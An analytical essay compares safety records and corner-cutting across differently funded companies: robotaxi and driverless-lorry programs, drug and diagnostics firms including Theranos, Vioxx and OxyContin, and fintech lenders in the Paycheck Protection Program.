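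People can also hurry for reasons that have little to do with money. Vogt had built his first self-driving prototype at 13, and a former employee told Mathews that he talked about deaths from drunk driving at almost every company meeting. Someone who believes that driverless cars will save thousands of lives may see each month of extra testing as a month of avoidable deaths, and might launch just as early with unlimited funding.

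Like Cruise, Waymo was losing money and had a rich parent company. But according to Mathews, it drove 20 million miles with people behind the wheel before putting fully driverless cars on the road. So Cruise's losses alone can't explain why it moved so fast.

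## Do better-funded self-driving programs have better safety records?

Comparing self-driving programs with different kinds of funding can help separate the effects on safety of current losses, scarce cash and a valuation that depends on autonomy.

The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox can keep losing money for as long as their parent companies, Alphabet and Amazon, are willing to fund them. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results separately, but the group of smaller businesses that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024, when Alphabet as a whole made a profit of about $100 billion. Waymo also raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. Amazon has owned Zoox since 2020.

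Tesla makes a profit, mostly from ordinary cars. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (Su, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts Tesla's earnings for the third quarter of 2026 at $787 million and its cash and short-term investments at $45.4 billion. Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on the day of that report, about 440 times annual earnings at that quarter's rate. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that revenue was flat and that operating income had fallen 56% in a year as spending on AI and robots rose. Most of the share price must therefore reflect expectations for robotaxis and other products that Tesla has yet to deliver on a large scale.

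Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, develops driverless lorries and has no wealthy parent company. It has lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year and depends on selling shares to outside investors.

### How Waymo works out its crash rate

Waymo has driven the most miles and publishes the most data. It says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that every operator must file with NHTSA.

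Waymo bases the human figure on police crash records from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. It then raises the number of injury crashes, because about 32% are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

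These steps give a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about 182 over that distance, or 82% fewer. It had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

The adjustments change the size of Waymo's advantage, but it would still have one without them. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes. The choice of human rate also affects how cities compare. Waymo has slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and only 71% in Phoenix, because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times as high as the one for Phoenix.

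IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion after excluding minor crashes from the federal records. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles and had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the reduction in crashes of all severities that IIHS counted was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

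In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This probably makes Waymo's injury rate look a little better, because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. However, crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less common, and an airbag can go off whether or not there is a passenger.

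Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

### Where Waymo has had trouble

Waymo compares itself with human drivers on ordinary streets, so its headline figures are weak evidence about freeway safety. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Six days earlier, three of them had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

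This was the second such restriction in a year. Sataua (2026) explains in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had led Waymo to pause its freeway rides and make changes. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its cars had passed buses stopped for children. Austin's school district had recorded further violations after an earlier update.

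Waymo could afford to keep its cars off freeways for another year, but it resumed freeway rides before it had fixed the problem. Having a wealthy parent company evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will wait for a fix. Waymo did pause freeway rides nationwide both times, though, even though California's order applied only in that state.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. Older versions of the system therefore drove many of the 271 million miles.

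### Tesla's much shorter record

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with employees on board as safety monitors. It started removing the monitors in January 2026, and by the end of September its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without them. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 driverless crashes in the federal records, or about 12 per million miles, and another 19 with monitors on board.

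We can't compare Tesla's 12 crashes per million miles with Waymo's 1.28, because IIHS removed the minor crashes from Waymo's figure. If 22% of Tesla's 24 crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS sample, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, twice Waymo's but lower than the human rate. But since 2025, companies no longer have to report the most minor crashes, so the serious share of Tesla's reports is probably higher. If half were that serious, Tesla's rate would be 6 per million miles, worse than human drivers. Someone would have to judge each of the 24 reports to find out.

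Some of these crashes clearly weren't Tesla's fault. Tesla reported two in the month to mid-July 2026, and in both a human driver hit a stationary robotaxi, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026). Motorhead describes only one driverless crash as sending someone to hospital, and in that one the car seems to have hit a pothole. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole at 29 mph in Dallas, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care.

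Tesla's one injury crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million miles, slightly better than Waymo's. But with only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8, so Tesla could be far safer than Waymo or four times as dangerous.

### Four times worse or eight times worse?

News stories in early 2026 reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four or eight times as often as people. The figures differ because Fortune (2026) compared the same 14 crashes, in an estimated 800,000 miles, with two estimates of how often people crash. Tesla estimates that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would be about 3.5 crashes over that distance. The other estimate, one crash every 500,000 miles, would be 1.6. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) added a third estimate that includes unreported crashes,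 which put Tesla's crash rate at 3.5 times the human rate.

The 500,000-mile figure probably understates how often human drivers crash by counting each crash once, whereas Waymo counts every vehicle involved. Waymo cites national data showing 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 500,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the same data show 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.6 crashes in 800,000 miles, and Tesla had about five times as many. This comparison still exaggerates the difference, because it includes all of Tesla's reported bumps but only the human crashes reported to police.

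The safety monitors also make the figures harder to interpret, because a monitor can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. A rate measured with monitors on board therefore reflects both the software and the monitor. Tesla's 14 crashes work out at 17.5 per million miles, worse than its later driverless rate of 12. Removing the monitors probably didn't make the cars safer. Tesla may have removed them first where the cars performed best, and it was also improving the software.

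### Remote drivers and hidden reports

Tesla lets remote operators steer its robotaxis when they get stuck. In July 2025 one operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, and Motorhead has since counted five. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

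The public learned about the first two only in May 2026. Until then, Tesla was the only operator that withheld its entire description of every crash, which it called confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora published theirs. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that most of the 17 crashes were not the system's fault. The secrecy had therefore made Tesla's record look worse overall, though it also hid some mistakes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the federal records of fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance are still partly redacted.

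Tesla's public claims haven't always matched its filings. In mid-2026, its head of AI software said the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, and that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary cars (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is hard to reconcile with the Houston crash, unless Tesla doesn't count remote driving as unsupervised.

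NHTSA has opened two inquiries into Tesla's robotaxis, though neither is a finding that the cars are unsafe. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on September 3, 2026. That same day, the agency opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incident reports and no crashes.

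The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board.

### Zoox, Aurora and Avride

Nobody outside Zoox can calculate its crash rate because the company doesn't disclose its driverless miles. IIHS found ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported. Zoox recalled its software several times in 2025, including once after a crash in Las Vegas and once because its vehicles had strayed across center lines. Recalls are an ambiguous measure of safety, since a company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will issue more recalls.

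A company that depends on outside investors can still delay a launch for safety, as Aurora did. In October 2024 it postponed its first driverless launch from the end of that year to April 2025 to finish its safety checks. It had raised nearly $500 million a few months earlier, so it could afford the delay. This fits the shipping example, in which a start-up waits once its funding is secure, but we don't know what Aurora would have done without the money.

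Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. It said the lorries didn't need one, but their manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for one. PACCAR makes its money from ordinary lorries, so here a profitable incumbent made a loss-making company more cautious.

By early 2026 Aurora had reported 250,000 driverless miles and no crash caused by its system, but that is too little driving to show much about safety. Even at the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses as a benchmark for city streets, a fleet would have a 39% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so a clean record there is even weaker evidence of safety.

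Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer owned by the computing company Nebius, has a more worrying federal record. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for them. Avride said its crashes per mile had steadily declined, but in August it recalled the software in 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Without Avride's mileage, we can't tell whether it crashes more often than its rivals or whether we just have more details about its crashes.

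### Two lorry companies that ran out of road

Starsky Robotics was the kind of cash-poor start-up the theory is about. In June 2019 it drove a lorry about nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody inside. A planned $20 million funding round fell through that November, and the company closed early the next year.

Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explained the failure in *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). He wrote that Starsky had spent nearly two years almost entirely on safety work before the highway run. Its engineers documented how the system could fail, built a backup and tested it until it broke. Investors couldn't see this work or check his claim that the run carried only a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident. They were more impressed by rivals whose lorries could sometimes change lanes by themselves.

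This is direct testimony that investors may not reward safety, but it comes from a founder explaining why his company failed. Seltz-Axmacher also blamed bad timing, since investors had become disappointed with self-driving technology in general. Starsky ran out of money, but by his account it didn't give up its safety work under the pressure.

TuSimple, which also developed driverless lorries, had more than $1 billion in cash. In April 2022 one of its lorries suddenly turned left on an Arizona freeway and hit a concrete barrier. Two employees were inside, but nobody was hurt. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old, after someone switched it on without restarting it properly.

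TuSimple blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this was misleading, because common safeguards would have stopped the lorry from obeying such an old command. Former employees said the company had been rushing to get driverless lorries to market. TuSimple could easily have paid for the missing safeguard, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation. But it had gone public a year earlier on the promise of driverless haulage and needed to show progress.

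### Losses, cash or valuation?

| Program | Losing money | Short of cash | Valuation rests mostly on autonomy | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes | No | Yes | Much better than human drivers on streets, repeated failures on freeways |
| Zoox | Yes | No | No, Amazon owns it | No crash rate, several recalls |
| Tesla | No | No | Yes | Too few driverless miles to judge, crashes by remote drivers |
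| Aurora | Yes | Not yet, but needs investors | Yes | No crash it attributes to its system, in few miles |
| TuSimple in 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Crash caused partly by missing safeguards |
| Starsky in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known injuries, in very few driverless miles |

Current losses are the worst guide to safety here. Waymo has lost billions of dollars, yet it has the only safety record that is both long and good. Tesla is profitable, but its self-driving cars haven't driven enough to show whether they are safer than human drivers.

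Scarce cash doesn't explain the safety records much better. Starsky was the only program in the table that was clearly running out of money, and it seems to have been careful. TuSimple had plenty of cash and left out a basic safeguard. But funding could still make the industry less safe without changing how any company behaves. If investors can't recognize safety work, careful start-ups will run out of money more often than less careful ones. Starsky would then be missing from later crash statistics because it was careful. We can't tell how common this is from one founder's account.

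The explanation that best fits the bad news at Tesla and TuSimple is that their valuations rested on autonomy. Tesla had a strong reason to make its robotaxis look advanced, and it withheld crash details that its competitors published. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for a single week, although Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

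However, Waymo and Aurora have the same kind of valuation, and their safety records are better than Tesla's, or at least no worse. Tesla has also been slow to expand, despite years of promises. *More On Robotaxis* (2026) quotes Musk telling investors that year that safety was the "constraint" on the rollout. That may have been an excuse for technology that wasn't ready, but we would also expect caution from a company that could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value after a fatal crash.

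### Too few programs to be sure

Only four of the six programs in the table still operate in the United States, and only Waymo has enough published miles for a reliable crash rate. With so few cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. If we tossed a coin for each of four programs to label its safety record good or bad, there would be 16 possible results. If three financial conditions each divided the programs differently, the chance that one of them matched the records perfectly would be 3 in 16, or 19%.

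The programs also differ in ways unrelated to their current finances. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as radar and cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Lorries on Texas freeways face different hazards from taxis in San Francisco. Management also varies, as it did between Waymo and Cruise when both had rich parent companies. Any of these could explain the differences in the table at least as well as funding.

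Experience may matter most. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Its own researchers counted 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects in its first million driverless miles. Most were minor, and none involved a reported injury. Tesla had fewer crashes per mile, with 24 in nearly 2 million miles, although Waymo's count included scrapes that Tesla might not have to report. So Tesla may not be doing worse than Waymo did at the same stage. Waymo has since had another 270 million miles to improve, and Alphabet paid for many of them.

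## Do cash-poor drug and diagnostics companies cut more corners?

Studies of drug development can compare more companies than studies of self-driving cars, because hundreds of drug companies with very different finances have put their products through similar trials. Drug companies must also convince a regulator, in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that a drug is safe and works before they can sell it, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

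The evidence comes from three phases of trials. Phase I typically looks for dangerous side effects in fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests whether the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III can involve thousands. Until the FDA approves a drug, it decides who may take it. The National Academies point out that the FDA's power to refuse approval gives it strong leverage when it asks a company for more data.

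A drug company that is running out of money can't simply launch early, but it can push a weak drug into another trial or keep quiet about a bad result. Financial pressure should therefore show in those decisions before it shows in harm to the public. The FDA seems to stop a larger share of drugs from smaller companies. According to Citeline's *Big Pharma Companies Have Higher US FDA Approval Percentage Than Everybody Else*, the agency approved a higher share of new drugs from the largest companies than from other companies between 2021 and early 2023.

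### Pushing weak drugs forward

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs from listed companies that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with young ones, which had less than $30 million in annual revenue and usually only one or two drugs in development.

A company that cares only about money should start Phase II if

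*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*.

Here *p* is the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* is what the drug would then be worth, *I* is the cost of the trial, and *A* is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Managers of a one-drug company also get a personal benefit *b* from continuing, because they may lose their jobs if the company stops. They continue if *pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*.

Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million and an abandoned drug is worth nothing. The trial is worth running if its chance of success is at least 12%. If continuing is worth $10 million to the managers, they will run it even if the chance is as low as 7%. But a company with only $4 million in the bank needs another $20 million from investors, who will pay only if the chance of success is at least 10%. By this argument, a shortage of cash makes a young company more selective.

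| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Young, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Young, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The results fit the argument well. Young companies moved more of their drugs into Phase II, but tumors shrank in about 6% of their patients there, compared with 12% at mature companies. Among drugs that reached Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 8.5% of those from young companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones. Most of the difference came from young companies with plenty of cash. The cash-poor ones behaved much more like mature companies.

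Young companies don't appear to have been taking long shots that would pay off well if they worked. Guedj and Scharfstein found that the young companies' drugs were no more novel than mature companies' drugs. The seven young-company drugs that reached the market averaged $12.7 million in first-year sales, compared with $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs, though seven is a small sample. Over-optimism is harder to rule out, because a founder who sincerely believes in a weak drug would make the same decision as one who is protecting a job.

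In the shipping example, a start-up waited once its next round of staged financing was certain, but here the better-funded start-ups were the ones that pressed on. This may be because a lorry company with secure funding can delay and still have a product, whereas a company that gives up its only drug may have nothing left. That suggests the pressure comes from depending on one undelivered product rather than from being close to running out of cash. However, "cash-poor" is relative, since the median young company spent $18 million a year on research and even $30 million would have covered more than a year and a half.

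The study didn't measure injuries. Patients in a hopeless trial may suffer side effects without benefit or miss a better treatment, but there are at most a few hundred of them, and they have agreed to take an experimental drug.

### Results that look too good

By convention, a trial result is statistically significant if a useless drug would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A company whose result just misses that threshold has a reason to adjust the analysis or leave the result unreported. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for signs of this in 12,621 results from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry.

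They found no pile-up of results just past the threshold, which widespread fiddling would produce and which other researchers have found in academic journals. But in Phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest, results became abruptly more common at the threshold and stayed more common beyond it. This suggests that some of these companies were leaving out failures. The jump appeared in the main results, which matter most for approval, but not in the secondary ones.

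Adda and colleagues then asked why Phase III trials succeed more often than Phase II trials. One innocent reason is that companies drop drugs that do badly in Phase II. At the ten largest companies, the share of significant results was 21.9 percentage points higher in Phase III, and dropping weak drugs explained all but 3.4 points of that. The smaller companies dropped fewer drugs after poor results, as Guedj and Scharfstein would predict, yet their share was 25.8 points higher in Phase III, and 18.4 points of that remained unexplained.

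The 18.4 points don't measure cheating, because the calculation assumes that a drug will do about as well in Phase III as it did in a similar Phase II trial. If smaller companies enlarge their trials more between the phases, they could get significant results more often without cheating. "Smaller" also covers every company outside the top ten, including some that make billions of dollars a year. Ottaviani suggests that managers of companies built around one or two projects are reluctant to give up, but The Medicine Maker's *A Matter of Trust* notes that there is little definitive evidence for this explanation.

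A follow-up by Decker and Ottaviani (2023) found the suspicious jump only in trials that sponsors had not registered in advance. Registering a trial and its main measure beforehand makes it harder for a company to change the measure or leave the trial unreported. Careful companies may also be more likely to register early, so the comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the difference.

### Results that never appear

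American law requires companies to post the results of many clinical trials within a year of finishing them. Axson, Mello and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies*, checked 42 companies whose new drugs the FDA had approved in 2016 and 2017. The typical large company (one of the industry's 20 most valuable) had met the legal requirements for all its relevant trials, while the typical smaller one had met them for 57%. The smaller companies had all got a drug approved, so they were unlikely to be the most financially desperate.

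In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41% on time and another 23% late. After adjusting for whether the sponsor was a company, sponsors with the most trials had about twelve times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. TranspariMED's *Most clinical trials run by small companies are missing results* (2019) reports that small companies had failed to post 72% of the results they owed in the US, based on industry data that TranspariMED didn't check. In Europe, the figure was 66% for small companies and 76% for universities, which have no shareholders.

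The universities' record suggests that many trial results go unposted because of poor administration. A start-up may have one overworked employee to do the paperwork that a large drug company gives to a whole department. A company that went bankrupt after a failed trial could easily leave the result unposted without deciding to hide it.

Companies also face little risk of legal penalties for not posting trial results. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the reporting rule had no results posted. The agency can impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but has never done so, and it has issued only eight formal notices of noncompliance, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Missing results can hurt patients if doctors prescribe a drug without knowing that it failed or caused harm in an unreported trial. None of these sources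 measured how often that happened.

### Theranos and the missing gate

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, began selling tests through Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013 without showing the FDA that they worked. It could do this because it kept its machines in its own laboratories. The FDA normally reviews testing equipment that a company sells to other laboratories, but for decades it chose not to enforce its rules for most tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. Another federal agency inspected such laboratories, but it didn't have to approve each test before patients could buy it.

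Holmes promised that Theranos could run more than 200 tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Its own device, the Edison, handled about a dozen. Staff ran most of the others on machines bought from companies such as Siemens, and altered some of those machines to accept tiny samples. They had to dilute the samples to get enough liquid, which made errors more likely.

According to Arizona's attorney general, Theranos sold about 1.5 million tests to roughly 176,000 people in the state, and later voided or corrected about one in ten results. One woman testified that Theranos's results had indicated she was losing her pregnancy, when it was healthy. Another said a test had wrongly indicated she had HIV. Nobody knows how many people took the wrong medicine or went undiagnosed, because a patient with a plausible but false result had no reason to question it.

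Theranos hid the problem from investors and inspectors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said the company staged demonstrations in which visitors believed its device was testing their blood, when it was often using other companies' machines. Holmes admitted adding the logos of two drug companies to reports that praised the technology. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos in 2015, wrote that staff showed laboratory inspectors the room with the commercial machines and kept them away from the one with the Edisons. When employees raised concerns, the company's lawyers threatened them.

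At Holmes's trial, the prosecution said that she had been "out of time and out of money" when she decided to lie. Theranos was short of cash in 2013, so this is one of the clearest cases of a company putting an unready product on sale as its money ran low. A shortage of cash may explain the launch, but it can't explain why Theranos kept testing patients for the next two years. The company then raised more than $700 million, and investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014, so it could have stopped testing patients and spent years fixing the device. It probably carried on because stopping would have exposed what it had told those investors.

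The FDA's clearance requirement did restrict Theranos when the agency finally enforced it. In 2015, FDA inspectors decided that the tiny tube Theranos used for finger-prick blood was a medical device that needed clearance. The company stopped using it for every test except one for herpes, its only test that had passed FDA review. Jurors convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A separate jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of both.

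Exact Sciences, another diagnostics company that was losing money in the same years, behaved very differently. It ran its bowel-cancer test in its own laboratory, so it could probably have avoided FDA review too. Instead, it tried the test on about 10,000 people and won FDA approval in August 2014. It had a financial reason to do so, because American health officials were considering at the same time whether Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, would pay for the test, and the company needed evidence to persuade them. Theranos's investors gave it hundreds of millions of dollars without seeing any sound evidence.

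In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in reviews of laboratories' own tests. A federal court in Texas struck it down the following year.

### Vioxx and OxyContin

Merck made a profit of $6.8 billion in 2003, the last full year in which it sold the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA had approved the drug in 1999, and a trial of about 8,000 people the next year found four to five times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen must have been protecting people's hearts, and kept promoting Vioxx. The label carried no warning about the results until April 2002.

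At that time the FDA lost most of its leverage over a company once it approved the company's drug. According to the National Academies, the agency could withdraw the approval or try to persuade the company to act. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007, partly because of Vioxx.

Merck stopped selling Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its own trials showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, less than its profit for 2003. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* describes other mass drug injuries in the 1990s and 2000s, with thousands or tens of thousands of claimants.

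Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by the Sackler family, began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The FDA had reviewed the drug and allowed a label stating that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Purdue's sales staff went further and told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading marketing, and in 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further crimes.

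Prescription opioids have been involved in more than a quarter of a million American overdose deaths since 1999. We can't blame Purdue for all of them, because many of the people who died took other companies' pills. The best evidence of its share comes from a 2022 comparison of states by the economists Abby Alpert, William Evans and colleagues. Five states had strict paperwork for opioid prescriptions in 1996, and Purdue marketed OxyContin less there. Overdose deaths then grew much more slowly in those states than elsewhere, which suggests that OxyContin and its marketing caused a substantial part of the epidemic.

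Neither Merck nor Purdue was short of money, but both needed a new product. Patents on several of Merck's best-selling drugs were about to expire when it launched Vioxx, and Purdue expected cheap competition for its older morphine pill. A profitable drug company can therefore depend on its next drug too, though failure would slow its growth rather than put it out of business. Purdue made large profits for two decades and still ended up without enough money to pay the legal claims against it. Its owners had taken more than $10 billion out of the company, some of it to pay taxes, before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

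### More frequent or less harmful?

Small drug companies probably do break the reporting rules more often. Axson and colleagues, DeVito and colleagues and TranspariMED all found evidence of this, and Adda and colleagues' results suggest that some of the missing results are not missing by chance. But these studies sort companies by size, and the only study that looked at cash found that young companies with less of it made better decisions. Small size and dependence on one product fit the evidence better than a shortage of cash does.

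Financial pressure can still affect safety at established manufacturers. Drug Discovery and Development describes a study of 939 recalls at 64 companies over 12 years. In it, makers of generic drugs (cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired) had more serious manufacturing recalls when they faced more competition. Competition tends to reduce profit margins, so this resembles the findings on factories and airlines, but a company with low margins can still be profitable.

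Small companies' misconduct has done less harm in total, mainly because it reached fewer people. About 20 million Americans took Vioxx, more than a hundred times the number who bought Theranos tests in Arizona. By Graham's estimate, the drug caused serious heart disease in between one in 230 and one in 140 Vioxx users. Theranos got about one result in ten wrong or couldn't confirm it was right, but most such results don't cause anything as serious as a heart attack, and nobody has counted the injuries. So we can't say whether the average Theranos customer was in more or less danger than the average Vioxx user.

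The comparison is also slightly unfair to profitable companies, because a drug has to sell very well before it can harm 100,000 people, and a company whose drug sells that well is no longer small or losing money. Purdue, for example, was a modest business before OxyContin. If the FDA approves a start-up's dangerous drug, the start-up will probably be profitable, or owned by a profitable company, by the time anyone can count the people harmed.

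## Did fast-growing financial start-ups neglect controls more than banks did?

A financial company can lose track of its customers' savings, lend public money to businesses that don't exist, or move cash for drug traffickers. These count as safety risks because they harm customers and the public, not just investors. To prevent them, a company needs controls, which means checking who its customers are, watching their transactions for signs of crime, and making sure its records match the money in the bank. This work grows with the number of customers.

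Many financial start-ups, or fintechs, lost money for years while signing up customers as fast as they could. If losses lead to carelessness, their controls should have been weaker than those of profitable banks. The best comparison comes from a government program in which fintechs and banks did the same job under the same rules.

### Lending with nothing at stake

Between April 2020 and May 2021, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion to small businesses to keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications. The government guaranteed the loans and forgave most of them, so a lender generally lost nothing if the borrower was fake. The lender still earned a fee. For loans of up to $50,000 in 2021, the fee was $2,500 or half the loan, whichever was smaller.

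Suppose one in ten applicants for a $20,000 loan is a fraudster, and a $50 check would catch them all. A lender risking its own money would pay for the check, because it would save an average of $2,000 per application. Under the program, the check would save the lender nothing, and the lender would lose its $2,500 fee each time it rejected a fraudster, so checking would cost it an average of $300 per application. The program therefore gave this lender a financial reason to be careless, which is a stronger effect than the weak incentive to be careful that Shavell describes in judgment-proof companies.

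Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for suspicious loans in the program's public records. They used four main warning signs:

- The business didn't appear in any state's register of companies.
- Several businesses had borrowed from the same home address.
- The loan implied unusually high pay for that industry and area.
- The borrower had reported a very different number of jobs to another relief program.

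None of these signs proves fraud, since two honest businesses can operate from the same house. But some patterns are hard to explain innocently. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022) describes 938 loans for "miscellaneous crop farming" in downtown Chicago, all for exactly $20,000.

McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that about 12% of all loans had at least one warning sign, compared with 23% of those from fintech lenders. Fintechs made roughly three in ten of the loans, so the rate at other lenders must have been about 7%, a third of the fintech rate. Griffin told Congress that fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent, a much bigger gap than this count gives. The gap widens under stricter tests. In an earlier version, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021) found that fintech loans were 2.7 times as likely to have one warning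 sign, but 4.7 times as likely to have one that another indicator confirmed.

Fraudsters also choose where to apply. Banks could lend to customers they already knew, while many fintechs dealt mostly with strangers, so a fintech that checked applicants as carefully as a bank might still have let more fraud through. The gap remained after Griffin and colleagues adjusted for borrower and loan type, but those adjustments can't fully account for differences in applicants' honesty.

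The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more of the blame on the government, which told lenders to hurry and guaranteed that they would be paid. That probably explains much of the total fraud. It doesn't explain why some lenders did so much worse than others under the same rules, or why suspicious lending by fintechs was four times as high in 2021 as during the initial rush at the start of the program.

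This is good evidence that many fintech lenders checked less than banks did, but it is little evidence about the effect of losing money. The four largest fintech lenders each collected about $1 billion in fees, so they were making a lot of money from the program. Square and Intuit, which also lent online, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, and both had large existing businesses and reputations to protect. Blueacorn, one of the companies that a congressional investigation criticized, had been set up to handle these loans and had no earlier business to lose. The difference seems to come more from franchise value, meaning the value of the existing business a company could lose, than from current profit.

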